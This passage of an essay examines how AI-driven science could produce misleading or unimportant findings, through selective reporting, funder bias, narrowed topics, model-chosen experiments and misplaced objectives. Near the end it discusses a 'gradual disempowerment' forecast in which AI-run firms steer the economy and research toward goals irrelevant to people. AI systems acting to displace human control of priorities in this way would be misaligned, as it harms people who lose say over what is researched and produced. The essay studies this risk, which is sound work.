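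Under many of the model's settings, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. No scientist cheated or withheld a result, and the propagandist reported only genuine findings.

A propagandist who funds research to discredit a newer treatment does best with many tiny studies. If the treatment works 55% of the time, 1,000 studies of one patient each would include about 450 in which it failed, and the propagandist could publish only those. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the treatment, leaving the propagandist with no unfavourable result to publish.

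Larger studies and larger differences between treatments therefore weaken the effect. The table shows how often a study has successes in half its patients or fewer.

| True success rate | 10 patients per study | 100 patients per study |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 70% | 15% | less than 0.01% |

Policy makers in the model also did better when they listened to more of the scientists. But adding scientists to the network did not generally help against a propagandist who shared other people's results. If each policy maker still heard from the same number of scientists, the additional scientists often just gave the propagandist more misleading studies to choose from. This suggests that a flood of small AI-run studies may not correct itself.

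The model assumes that policy makers never ask why they are seeing these particular results. They also sometimes count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues found that the propagandist had less influence when they removed the double counting, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists. They suggest that readers could adjust for a biased source, but leave modeling this to future work.

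Selection can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In another version of the model, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reports everything. A language model that summarised a one-sided literature by citing one study for and one against could have the same effect.

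### Favouring researchers for their methods

A funder can bias a field by supporting researchers whose methods tend to give the results it wants, even if no results are hidden. Holman and Bruner (2017) illustrate this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many cardiologists believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, because most heart attacks followed one. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

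Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and their measure became the default even for researchers without industry funding. In 1989 a randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

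The short studies may have measured heartbeats accurately. The error was assuming that a steadier heartbeat meant a lower risk of death, which those studies could not test. Holman and Bruner point out that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone, since Morganroth held the same views before he worked with them. When Winkle, another researcher they funded, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

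In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each researcher has a method that makes an option look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials.

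Suppose, for example, that five of the 20 researchers use a flattering method and that everyone runs 75 trials per round. A newcomer then has about a 25% chance of learning the flattering method. If the company pays each of the five to run another 100 trials, they run 875 of the 2,000 trials, and the chance rises to about 44%. Each newcomer who learns the method can also receive funding and pass it on.

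In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, although it did not change how any of them weighed evidence. The effect disappeared when they all used the same methods, because the company then had no reason to favour one researcher over another. Variety in methods can help a field escape a shared blind spot, but it also lets a funder choose which methods to support.

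An independent public funder made the bias worse when it supported the most productive researchers, because some of them were productive only thanks to the company. Reliability improved when the funder ignored trials the company had paid for.

The model leaves out the important possibility that researchers might notice that their methods disagree and design a better test. Cardiologists eventually did this by counting deaths, but only after doctors had prescribed the drugs widely. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial.

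The same pressure could arise among AI scientists. If a company gave more computing time and laboratory access to the systems whose methods made its products look good, those systems would produce a growing share of the literature. Developers might then train new systems on that literature, spreading the methods faster than researchers can by training one another.

### AI users and the range of topics

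The best-known evidence that AI has narrowed the questions scientists ask is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a study accepted by *Nature*. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences, and used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 (0.75%) that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, but the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than the other papers.

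To measure that range, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together in an abstract space. In each field they drew random samples of 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

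The figure therefore compares two groups of papers. It does not show that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics than it did before AI, although the paper's summary can easily be read that way. Adding AI papers to a field does not remove the topics already there. The field would narrow only if scientists neglected other topics to do AI work, and a comparison of two samples cannot show whether they did.

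The difference in productivity is not good evidence of cause and effect either, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to take up AI. Hao and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing scientists who began using AI in their third year with others who had similar early records and never used it. By their tenth year, the AI users were publishing only 9.61% more papers per year. The threefold figure comes from a slightly different comparison, but this much smaller difference suggests that much of the raw difference comes from who adopts AI. Matching on early records cannot rule out differences in ambition or resources, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully identify the causal link.

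One plausible reason AI papers cover a smaller range than other papers is that AI methods need data. The more often papers on a topic mentioned data, the more of them used AI, and this correlation rose from 0.24 in the era of older machine learning to 0.43 in the era of large language models. A topic's earlier citations and its priority for funders had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers used. Scientists may therefore be choosing topics that have more data. However, this explanation is incomplete, because AI papers still covered a smaller range when the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data.

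Other studies give a mixed picture. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields the five most common topics make up a larger share of AI-using works than of other works, by 20 percentage points. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) instead compares papers from before and after language models arrived. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in the health and life sciences, and fell faster after 2022, but much of the similarity between papers came from their format.

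Two further studies point towards more variety. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists worked across a broader set of fields after language models spread, though it presents this evidence as descriptive, not causal. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use with more unusual combinations of earlier work, particularly when researchers apply existing AI tools to their own subject. These findings can be consistent with those of Hao and colleagues. A biologist who applies a standard image-recognition program to cells combines two literatures in a new way, but many other biologists with large collections of images may do the same.

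The effect could also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI of limited ability encourages small steps by making work on well-understood subjects cheaper, and only highly capable AI leads scientists towards more novel research. Most of the AI papers that Hao and colleagues studied used older methods under human direction, so they provide little evidence about AI scientists that choose their own experiments.

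Premise 6 can also hold when the range of topics is smaller. Hao and colleagues accept that concentrated attention may help replication, and a crowded topic might receive more severe tests than a neglected one. The danger is greatest when those working on a topic all use the same method.

### Monocultures

Narrowing is harder to correct if scientists do not notice it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that reliance on AI could narrow science and hide the narrowing. They borrow the word "monoculture" from farming, where planting a single crop leaves a field vulnerable to a single disease.

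In a monoculture of knowing, one way of asking questions and judging the answers crowds out the alternatives. A monoculture built around AI might favour questions that researchers can answer by making predictions from large amounts of data. Scientists could then have what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth, believing that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, much as Eddington's fisherman takes his catch for a sample of the whole sea.

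Messeri and Crockett also warn of a monoculture of knowers, in which one standpoint dominates, along with its values and assumptions. They link this to the illusion that an AI tool has no standpoint or can represent all standpoints, when it reflects its training data and developers.

Messeri and Crockett point out that scientists have to rely on other people's expertise because nobody can know everything. Experiments in psychology suggest that people trust AI more when a task seems objective, when human bias seems harmful and when they have too much work. Research often fits this description, so scientists may come to treat an AI tool as a trusted colleague and stop asking what it leaves out. Messeri and Crockett say that only some uses of AI carry these risks, and they do not conclude that scientists should avoid it.

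This argument is about what could happen, and no measurements yet support it here. A hypothesis that an AI system never proposes leaves no sign that it is missing. A sceptic could answer that powerful instruments have always drawn scientists towards certain questions, but earlier gaps could be easier to see. X-ray crystallography, for example, favoured proteins that form crystals. Biologists could see when no crystal had formed, so they knew which proteins they were missing and developed other methods for them.

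Using several AI systems may not solve the problem. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites work in which the errors of leading models from four providers had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. That work attributes the similarity to shared training data. If that explanation is right, laboratories using models from different companies could still neglect many of the same experiments.

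### More hypotheses than laboratory slots

AI systems can propose far more hypotheses than laboratories can test, so somebody has to choose which ones to test. If a model does the choosing, its choices also determine what evidence will be available to correct it.

A laboratory that can run 100 experiments a month might have 10,000 proposed electrolytes, half from familiar chemical families and half from unfamiliar ones. Its model predicts that 20% of the familiar compounds will work, but only 2% of the unfamiliar ones. The laboratory tests 100 familiar compounds, and 20 of them work. The prediction looks accurate, so the laboratory tests familiar compounds again the next month. Even if 30% of the unfamiliar compounds would have worked, the laboratory would not find out, because it has tested none of them.

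The scientists in Weatherall and colleagues' model can be misled in a similar way without a propagandist. If unlucky early results convince all of them that the newer action is worse, they stop trying it and learn nothing more about it. In the reported simulations, the scientists failed to reach the truth in at most about 10% of runs. The share would depend on the number of scientists, the size of their studies and how much better the newer action was.

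Human laboratory heads can also overlook good compounds, but they have different training and hunches, so one may test what another neglects. If they all follow the same model's ranking, a compound the model ranks low will be near the bottom of every laboratory's list.

The experiments with the highest predicted chance of success are not necessarily the ones that would teach a laboratory most. When a model is almost certain that a compound will work, a successful test hardly changes anyone's beliefs. That may be acceptable if the laboratory needs a working battery, but if it wants to find errors in its model, it should also test some compounds for which the model could be badly wrong.

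### Registers, random tests and rivals

There are several remedies, each for a different kind of selection. In preregistration, researchers publicly record a hypothesis and a planned test before they see the result, which lets others see when a result has not been reported. Preregistration is already mandatory for clinical trials. Bisht and colleagues think it would be easier for AI scientists than for people, because software could send each hypothesis to a public database automatically, so that leaving one out would take a deliberate decision.

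The ten-patient studies show how much a register could help. Suppose it lists 27 studies, of which only ten have published results, and readers know that the publisher holds back every study with six or more successes. If the treatment works 60% of the time, 63% of studies will have that many successes. If it works 40% of the time, only 17% will. Each missing study therefore favours the treatment by a factor of about 3.8. Together the 17 missing studies outweigh the published ones, and the odds in favour of the treatment become

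3.8¹⁷ / 130 ≈ 55 million to one

Studies also go unpublished because equipment breaks or money runs out, so readers cannot interpret every gap this way. It would be better to require researchers to report the result of every registered experiment. An automated laboratory could enforce both registration and reporting by running only registered experiments and sending the instrument's readings straight to the register. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to get researchers to agree on a central register and comply with it.

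Preregistration does not make a test more severe. A laboratory could register ten easy tests, publish all ten passes and still have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. The cardiologists could have registered every study of heartbeats without anyone learning that the drugs killed patients. A register would help against easy tests only if it included an estimate of how often a false hypothesis would pass, which other researchers could then dispute.

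Randomly chosen tests are a better remedy when a model decides what a laboratory examines. The laboratory with 10,000 electrolytes could reserve ten of its 100 experiments for compounds drawn at random from the unfamiliar families. If the model's predictions were right, the laboratory would have about two fewer successes a month. If 30% of the unfamiliar compounds worked, the ten experiments would produce three successes on average. Three successes in ten experiments are about 320 times more probable if the true rate is 30% than if it is 2%, so a single month would usually be enough to show that the model was wrong.

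Random choice works well here because the error affects a large share of the neglected compounds. It is much less useful for finding a rare error. If only five of 1,000 possible tests would expose an error, ten tests chosen at random have about a 5% chance of including one of them. Random choice is also limited to the experiments on the list, so it cannot find an error that none of them would expose.

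One reason to let rivals choose some of the experiments is that they can test directly for the faults they suspect. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness did this for a study that *Nature* published in 2025, and the results challenged both theories. Working alone, neither group would have had much reason to look for the evidence against its own theory.

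Rival researchers might also choose a bad test, such as one so demanding that true hypotheses fail it 90% of the time and false ones 95% of the time. Ten failures would then reduce the odds that the hypothesis is true by a factor of only 1.7, the same factor by which ten passes of the easy test would raise them. Both sides therefore need to agree beforehand on how probable each result would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. If they can't agree, the dispute would at least show which auxiliary assumptions they need to test first.

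Letting a rival AI system choose some of the experiments is useful only if its predictions differ from the proposer's. A laboratory could check this beforehand by having both systems predict the results of the proposed experiments. If their predictions are nearly identical, the results cannot show which system is right, and the laboratory would do better to have a human critic choose the rival's share of the experiments or to pick them at random.

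## Whether true findings are the ones people need

A laboratory could register every experiment, let rivals choose some of them, interpret all the results correctly and still spend ten years on questions that matter to nobody. Its findings would be true, but the seventh premise, that science serves human interests, would fail even though the other six held.

### What makes a truth worth finding

A grain of sand contains either an odd or an even number of atoms, but nobody has a reason to find out which. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher argues that science seeks significant truths, and that significance depends on context. He points out that anyone who cared only about avoiding false beliefs could accept nothing. Scientists risk being wrong because they want to know particular things.

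Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, explains why it is difficult to define significance without mentioning people. Defining a significant truth as one that leads to further truths is not enough, because a truth that only helps people catalogue trivia is still trivial. The further truths must be significant too, which leaves significance undefined. Counting truths does not help either, because almost any inquiry leads to infinitely many.

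Kitcher draws significance as a graph, in which arrows show how one question gets its importance from another. Magnus gives the example of syphilis. Before anyone identified the bacterium that causes it, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, because the pattern might be a clue to the cause. After the discovery, the question lost its significance, although its answer was still true.

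Kitcher traces the significance of research questions back to practical needs, such as staying healthy, and to what he calls natural curiosity, for example about how living things grow or what the past was like. Carnegie Council's *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, a discussion of his book, raises the worry that cosmology and palaeontology might have no place in a science that served only practical goals. Curiosity gives them a place, since a child can be fascinated by a fossil Tyrannosaurus even if dinosaurs have no use. But both needs and curiosity belong to people. A compound conducts ions whether or not anyone cares, but its conductivity is worth measuring only if somebody wants a battery or wonders how ions move.

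### Well-ordered science

People have different needs and interests, so a society has to combine them somehow. Kitcher rejects a simple vote on research projects. He expects it would produce a "tyranny of the ignorant", in which voters favour short-term benefits and a few fashionable topics because they do not know what other research could offer.

He imagines an ideal discussion instead, among representatives of everyone in the society. They learn what each line of research might reveal, revise their preferences, and explain them to one another. They then agree on a list of outcomes they want, or vote if they can't agree. Experts with no personal stake estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes. An arbitrator uses the list and the estimates to draw up the best research agenda for each possible budget, and the representatives choose one. They also set moral limits on experiments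 and, once the results arrive, decide how to apply them.

Kitcher calls science well-ordered if its agenda, its moral limits and its applications match what this discussion would produce. Nobody has to hold the discussion, which would be impossibly long. Voters would not decide what is true. Longino (2022), in *Science and the Common Good*, summarises the proposal as giving the public control over the agenda and applications of research but not its methods.

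A choice can be bad by this standard even when the science is sound. One argument for mapping the human genome was that it would help prevent the births of children with devastating genetic diseases. Kitcher replies that anyone who wants fewer children to have such poor lives should also care about lead. Around a million American children were living in apartments with toxic levels of it, and there was no programme to remove it, although the techniques already existed.

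Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that there is no reason to judge science against an imaginary democratic discussion. Magnus makes a narrower objection, that the discussion would not produce a precise agenda for basic research because that agenda depends on what people happen to be curious about. He thinks the ideal can still show why some arrangements are better than others. This more limited use seems defensible, since a critic doesn't need to rank every possible project to see that scientists should have given lead more attention.

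### Discoveries that nobody planned

Many scientists think nobody should steer curiosity-driven research. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) lists discoveries that nobody had planned, including penicillin, prions, the cosmic microwave background and the link between a stomach bacterium and ulcers. Jeannot believes such surprises depend on thousands of researchers following their own curiosity, including in directions no committee has approved.

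Examples of unplanned discoveries are a good reason not to plan every project, but they do not show how often unplanned research succeeds, because nobody lists the projects that found nothing. The discoverers also had some direction. Alexander Fleming found penicillin while studying bacteria at a hospital, and Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the microwave background while trying to explain noise in an antenna at a telephone company's laboratory. *Scientific Promise* (2026) accepts that nobody can know the outcome of research in advance, but argues that indicators of promise can guide the choice of projects.

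Kitcher's account can also accommodate the objection. Representatives who knew how Fleming found penicillin might reserve part of the budget for projects that scientists choose for themselves. People would still be deciding how much research to leave unplanned.

The argument for letting scientists choose their own research does not necessarily apply to AI scientists. A biologist who follows her curiosity satisfies at least her own interest, and probably other people's. An AI system that explored just as freely might make as many surprising discoveries without satisfying any person's interest.

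### Information and value

An AI scientist that chooses experiments needs a rule for comparing them. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced a natural candidate, which he derived from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It measures how much an experiment will reduce uncertainty on average. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

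H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An experiment that settles the question removes all of this uncertainty, so it provides H(p) bits on average.

Suppose a laboratory has one free slot. It can settle whether a crystal is ordered or disordered, which is an even-odds question, or whether a drug with a 10% chance of being toxic really is toxic. The crystal test provides H(0.5) = 1 bit, and the drug test provides

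H(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.47 bits

A laboratory that wanted as much information as possible would test the crystal.

In this example, a wrong guess about the crystal is a loss of 1, releasing a toxic drug is a loss of 100 and withholding a safe one is a loss of 20. Without a test, a guess about the crystal has an expected loss of 0.5. Releasing the drug has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so releasing it is better. A conclusive test reduces the expected loss to zero in both cases, so it is worth 0.5 for the crystal and 10 for the drug.

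| | Crystal test | Drug test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Expected cost without the test | 0.5 | 10 |
| Value of the test | 0.5 | 10 |

The drug test is worth 20 times as much as the crystal test, although it provides less than half the information. If a company were about to build a factory around the crystal and a wrong guess would cost 50, the crystal test would be worth 25 and should come first. Each test would still provide the same number of bits. The ranking would change only because the consequences for people had changed, and neither experiment measures those.

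A test can provide more information but be worth less, even when the question and the costs stay the same. If the drug had a one-in-six chance of being toxic, releasing and withholding it would have the same expected cost. The test would then provide 0.65 bits and be worth 16.7. If the chance were one in two, the test would provide a full bit but be worth only 10, because withholding the drug would already be a fairly safe choice.

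Lindley proposed his measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge", not for approving drugs. But even someone who wants only knowledge finds some questions more interesting than others, and a question about the number of atoms in a grain of sand can also be worth one bit. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that there is no general agreement on what makes a measure of information valid. A different measure might rank the two tests differently, but it could reflect the harm of a toxic drug only if someone supplied a figure for that harm.

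### How much evidence is enough

The consequences of a mistake also affect what researchers should conclude after an experiment. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk." In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. He thought people should demand more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

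In the drug example, releasing a toxic drug does 100 units of harm and withholding a safe one does 20. If p is the probability that the drug is toxic, releasing it is the better choice when 100p is less than 20(1 − p), so when p is below one in six. For a headache remedy that people could easily do without, withholding a safe drug might do only 1 unit of harm. The threshold would then be 1 in 101, or about 1%.

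Suppose a test identifies 90% of toxic drugs and clears 90% of safe ones. If a drug has a 10% chance of being toxic before the test, a clean result lowers that chance to 1.2%. That is well below the threshold for the first drug but slightly too high for the headache remedy, which needs a second test. Two chemists with the same data and probabilities could therefore be right to make opposite decisions.

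Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and let others decide. An AI scientist could report "1.2%" and leave the decision to a regulator, which would keep the harms of a wrong decision in the open. But Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that scientists make similar judgements before they have any probability to report. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who classifies unclear slides as cancerous will cause more false alarms but miss fewer cancers than one who classifies them as harmless.

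Software that classifies slides or discards outliers applies a threshold, perhaps thousands of times a day, and its developers may have set that threshold without thinking about who would suffer from each kind of error. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that researchers and the people affected should sometimes choose methods together, because those choices can involve value judgments.

### Who sets the objectives

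The costs in these examples were assumed, but in a real laboratory someone or something has to supply them. People can state an objective, give the system a proxy that is easy to measure, or leave the choice to the system.

In most current systems, people still make the main choices. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) distinguishes between setting a research area, choosing a specific question and selecting which results to report. The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, works in a subfield its user specifies. Google's AI co-scientist starts from a goal scientists give it. The developers of a later version of The AI Scientist also picked its most promising paper to submit to a workshop. But *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* introduces a system that chooses its own question, so people may not keep that role for long.

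*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a new AI model for mathematics and search, includes a small survey in which nine of the model's developers rated how independently AI had worked on 11 kinds of task. Their ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-level scale, and only at level 5 does AI also identify the research objectives. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, found three systems with no disclosed human intervention, though a person still had to start them. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes the highest levels of autonomy as targets that most systems have not reached. These ratings rely heavily on what developers say about their own systems, but all three papers suggest that most systems still depend on people to some extent.

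A person may have formal control and still contribute little. Heidari and Mohseni note that nobody can observe whether a researcher chose a question or accepted the one an AI system had ranked first. They therefore propose that a named researcher be accountable for each question, give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject the system's proposals. This would not prevent lazy choices, but it would let colleagues challenge the reasons.

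The people who state an objective may also represent few others. In late 2025 the US Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity in ten years by connecting AI systems with supercomputers and the department's national laboratories. Jeannot argues that a small number of political and industrial leaders set the mission's priorities and deliberately left out climate science. Research on energy and materials could still help to reduce emissions, so the omission may matter less than he suggests. He makes a broader and stronger argument that once most researchers depend on such an infrastructure, questions outside its agenda become slower and more expensive to study.

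Proxies cause a different problem. Bisht and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary who relied heavily on statistics to judge progress in the Vietnam War. People who commit it measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest, assume it is unimportant and finally deny that it exists. AI makes this more likely because developers need numerical scores to train and evaluate a system.

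A funder who compared laboratories by the bits of information they gained, using Lindley's measure, could reward the less valuable work. A laboratory that ran 100 crystal tests like the one above would gain 100 bits from work worth 50, while one that ran 100 of the drug tests would gain 47 bits from work worth 1,000.

Bisht and colleagues add that researchers with a powerful AI tool often look for problems that suit it instead of starting from a need. In their judgement, almost all current use of AI in science is of this kind. They did not measure this, but it fits the evidence that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics.

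The third possibility is that AI systems choose their own objectives. King describes several ways they could find questions, such as looking for contradictions between papers or measurements that existing theories predict badly. They could also work backwards from a human goal, such as curing a disease. He calls the importance of a question "partly epistemic and partly social". A system can estimate the epistemic part, for instance by calculating how much an answer would reduce uncertainty. The social part includes figures like the 100 and the 20 in the drug example, which have to come from people.

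An AI system might learn those figures by studying people. Heidari and Mohseni consider a system that understands human values perfectly. They would welcome its proposals but still want people to decide, because people form their values partly by deliberating about them. They compare the system to a perfect election forecast, and people would still need to vote even if they had one.

Heidari and Mohseni draw on Kitcher, but his standard only partly supports them. It requires the research agenda to match the outcome of an ideal discussion, however a society arrives at that agenda. Magnus even remarks that a benevolent central office might come closest, and by the same reasoning so might a sufficiently good AI system. Heidari and Mohseni therefore also need their claim that the process of choosing matters in itself. Readers who doubt that claim can still accept their more practical argument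 that people need a check independent of the system whose proposals they are judging. Nobody could confirm that an AI system had predicted people's considered preferences without asking at least some of them.

### Products that people can refuse

The best reply to these worries is that technology built on scientific findings has to work for the people who use it. If an electrolyte conducts well but decomposes when it touches lithium, the batteries fail and customers stop buying them, which gives the manufacturer a reason to fund research on stability. Nobody has to write down a list of values, because the manufacturer can learn from sales what people want enough to pay for, which it can't learn by measuring conductivity.

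This feedback corrects many bad proxies, but it is incomplete even when every customer is human. Kitcher points out that companies and politicians can do better by ignoring a small, scattered group if it costs a lot to start helping it. People's wealth matters as well as their number. Suppose a treatment for one disease would sell to a million people at $100 each, and a treatment for another would sell to ten million people at $2 each. The first would bring in $100 million and the second only $20 million. If each cost $50 million to develop, a company would develop only the first, although the second would help ten times as many people.

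Customers can also choose only among the products on sale. Kitcher uses a hypothetical history of the contraceptive pill to show how an early decision about what to develop can perpetuate itself. In this history, women would have preferred a pill for men, but researchers ignored them and developed one for women. By the time anyone worked on a male pill, the female pill had been improved for years. Women might then buy the female pill because it was cheaper and safer, even if they would have preferred an equally good male one, and the sales figures would look like approval.

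Some harms are invisible to users. No individual doctor could tell which deaths the drugs for irregular heartbeats had caused, because people with heart disease often die anyway. Companies can also influence what customers want, and Kitcher expects them to steer it toward whatever is most profitable.

A product may also serve its users while harming other people. Magnus mentions research on increasing the yield of nuclear warheads, which matters only because of military or commercial aims. A warhead that works as designed satisfies the government that ordered it while harming the people in the target city, who never had a chance to refuse it.

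The users of an AI scientist's work might not be people. Suppose one AI scientist writes a program to control furnaces, and other AI scientists use it in their laboratories. The program has to work, and if it does, that is evidence that its model of heat flow is roughly correct. So practical use can still check whether findings are true when no people are involved, but it no longer shows what people need.

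In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how a whole economy could come to serve people less. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and people have money to spend mainly because their work is valuable. If AI systems replaced most workers and also made more of the decisions about buying and investing, companies would have less reason to produce what people want. Economic activity could then increasingly serve what Kulveit and colleagues call "human-irrelevant goals".

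Suppose people control 70% of all spending and AI-run companies control 30%. People spend a tenth of their money on medicines, and the companies spend a tenth of theirs on cooling for data centres. Medicines then account for 7% of all spending and cooling for 3%. If people's share of spending fell to 10%, medicines would account for 1% and cooling for 9%. People would need medicines as much as before, but developers would have far more reason to fund research on cooling.

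This is a forecast. Data centres currently earn money largely by serving people, so spending on cooling can still reflect human needs. Governments could also redistribute income to people, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. People could then still refuse a product they disliked, but their refusal would matter less to a developer that earned most of its revenue from AI-run companies.
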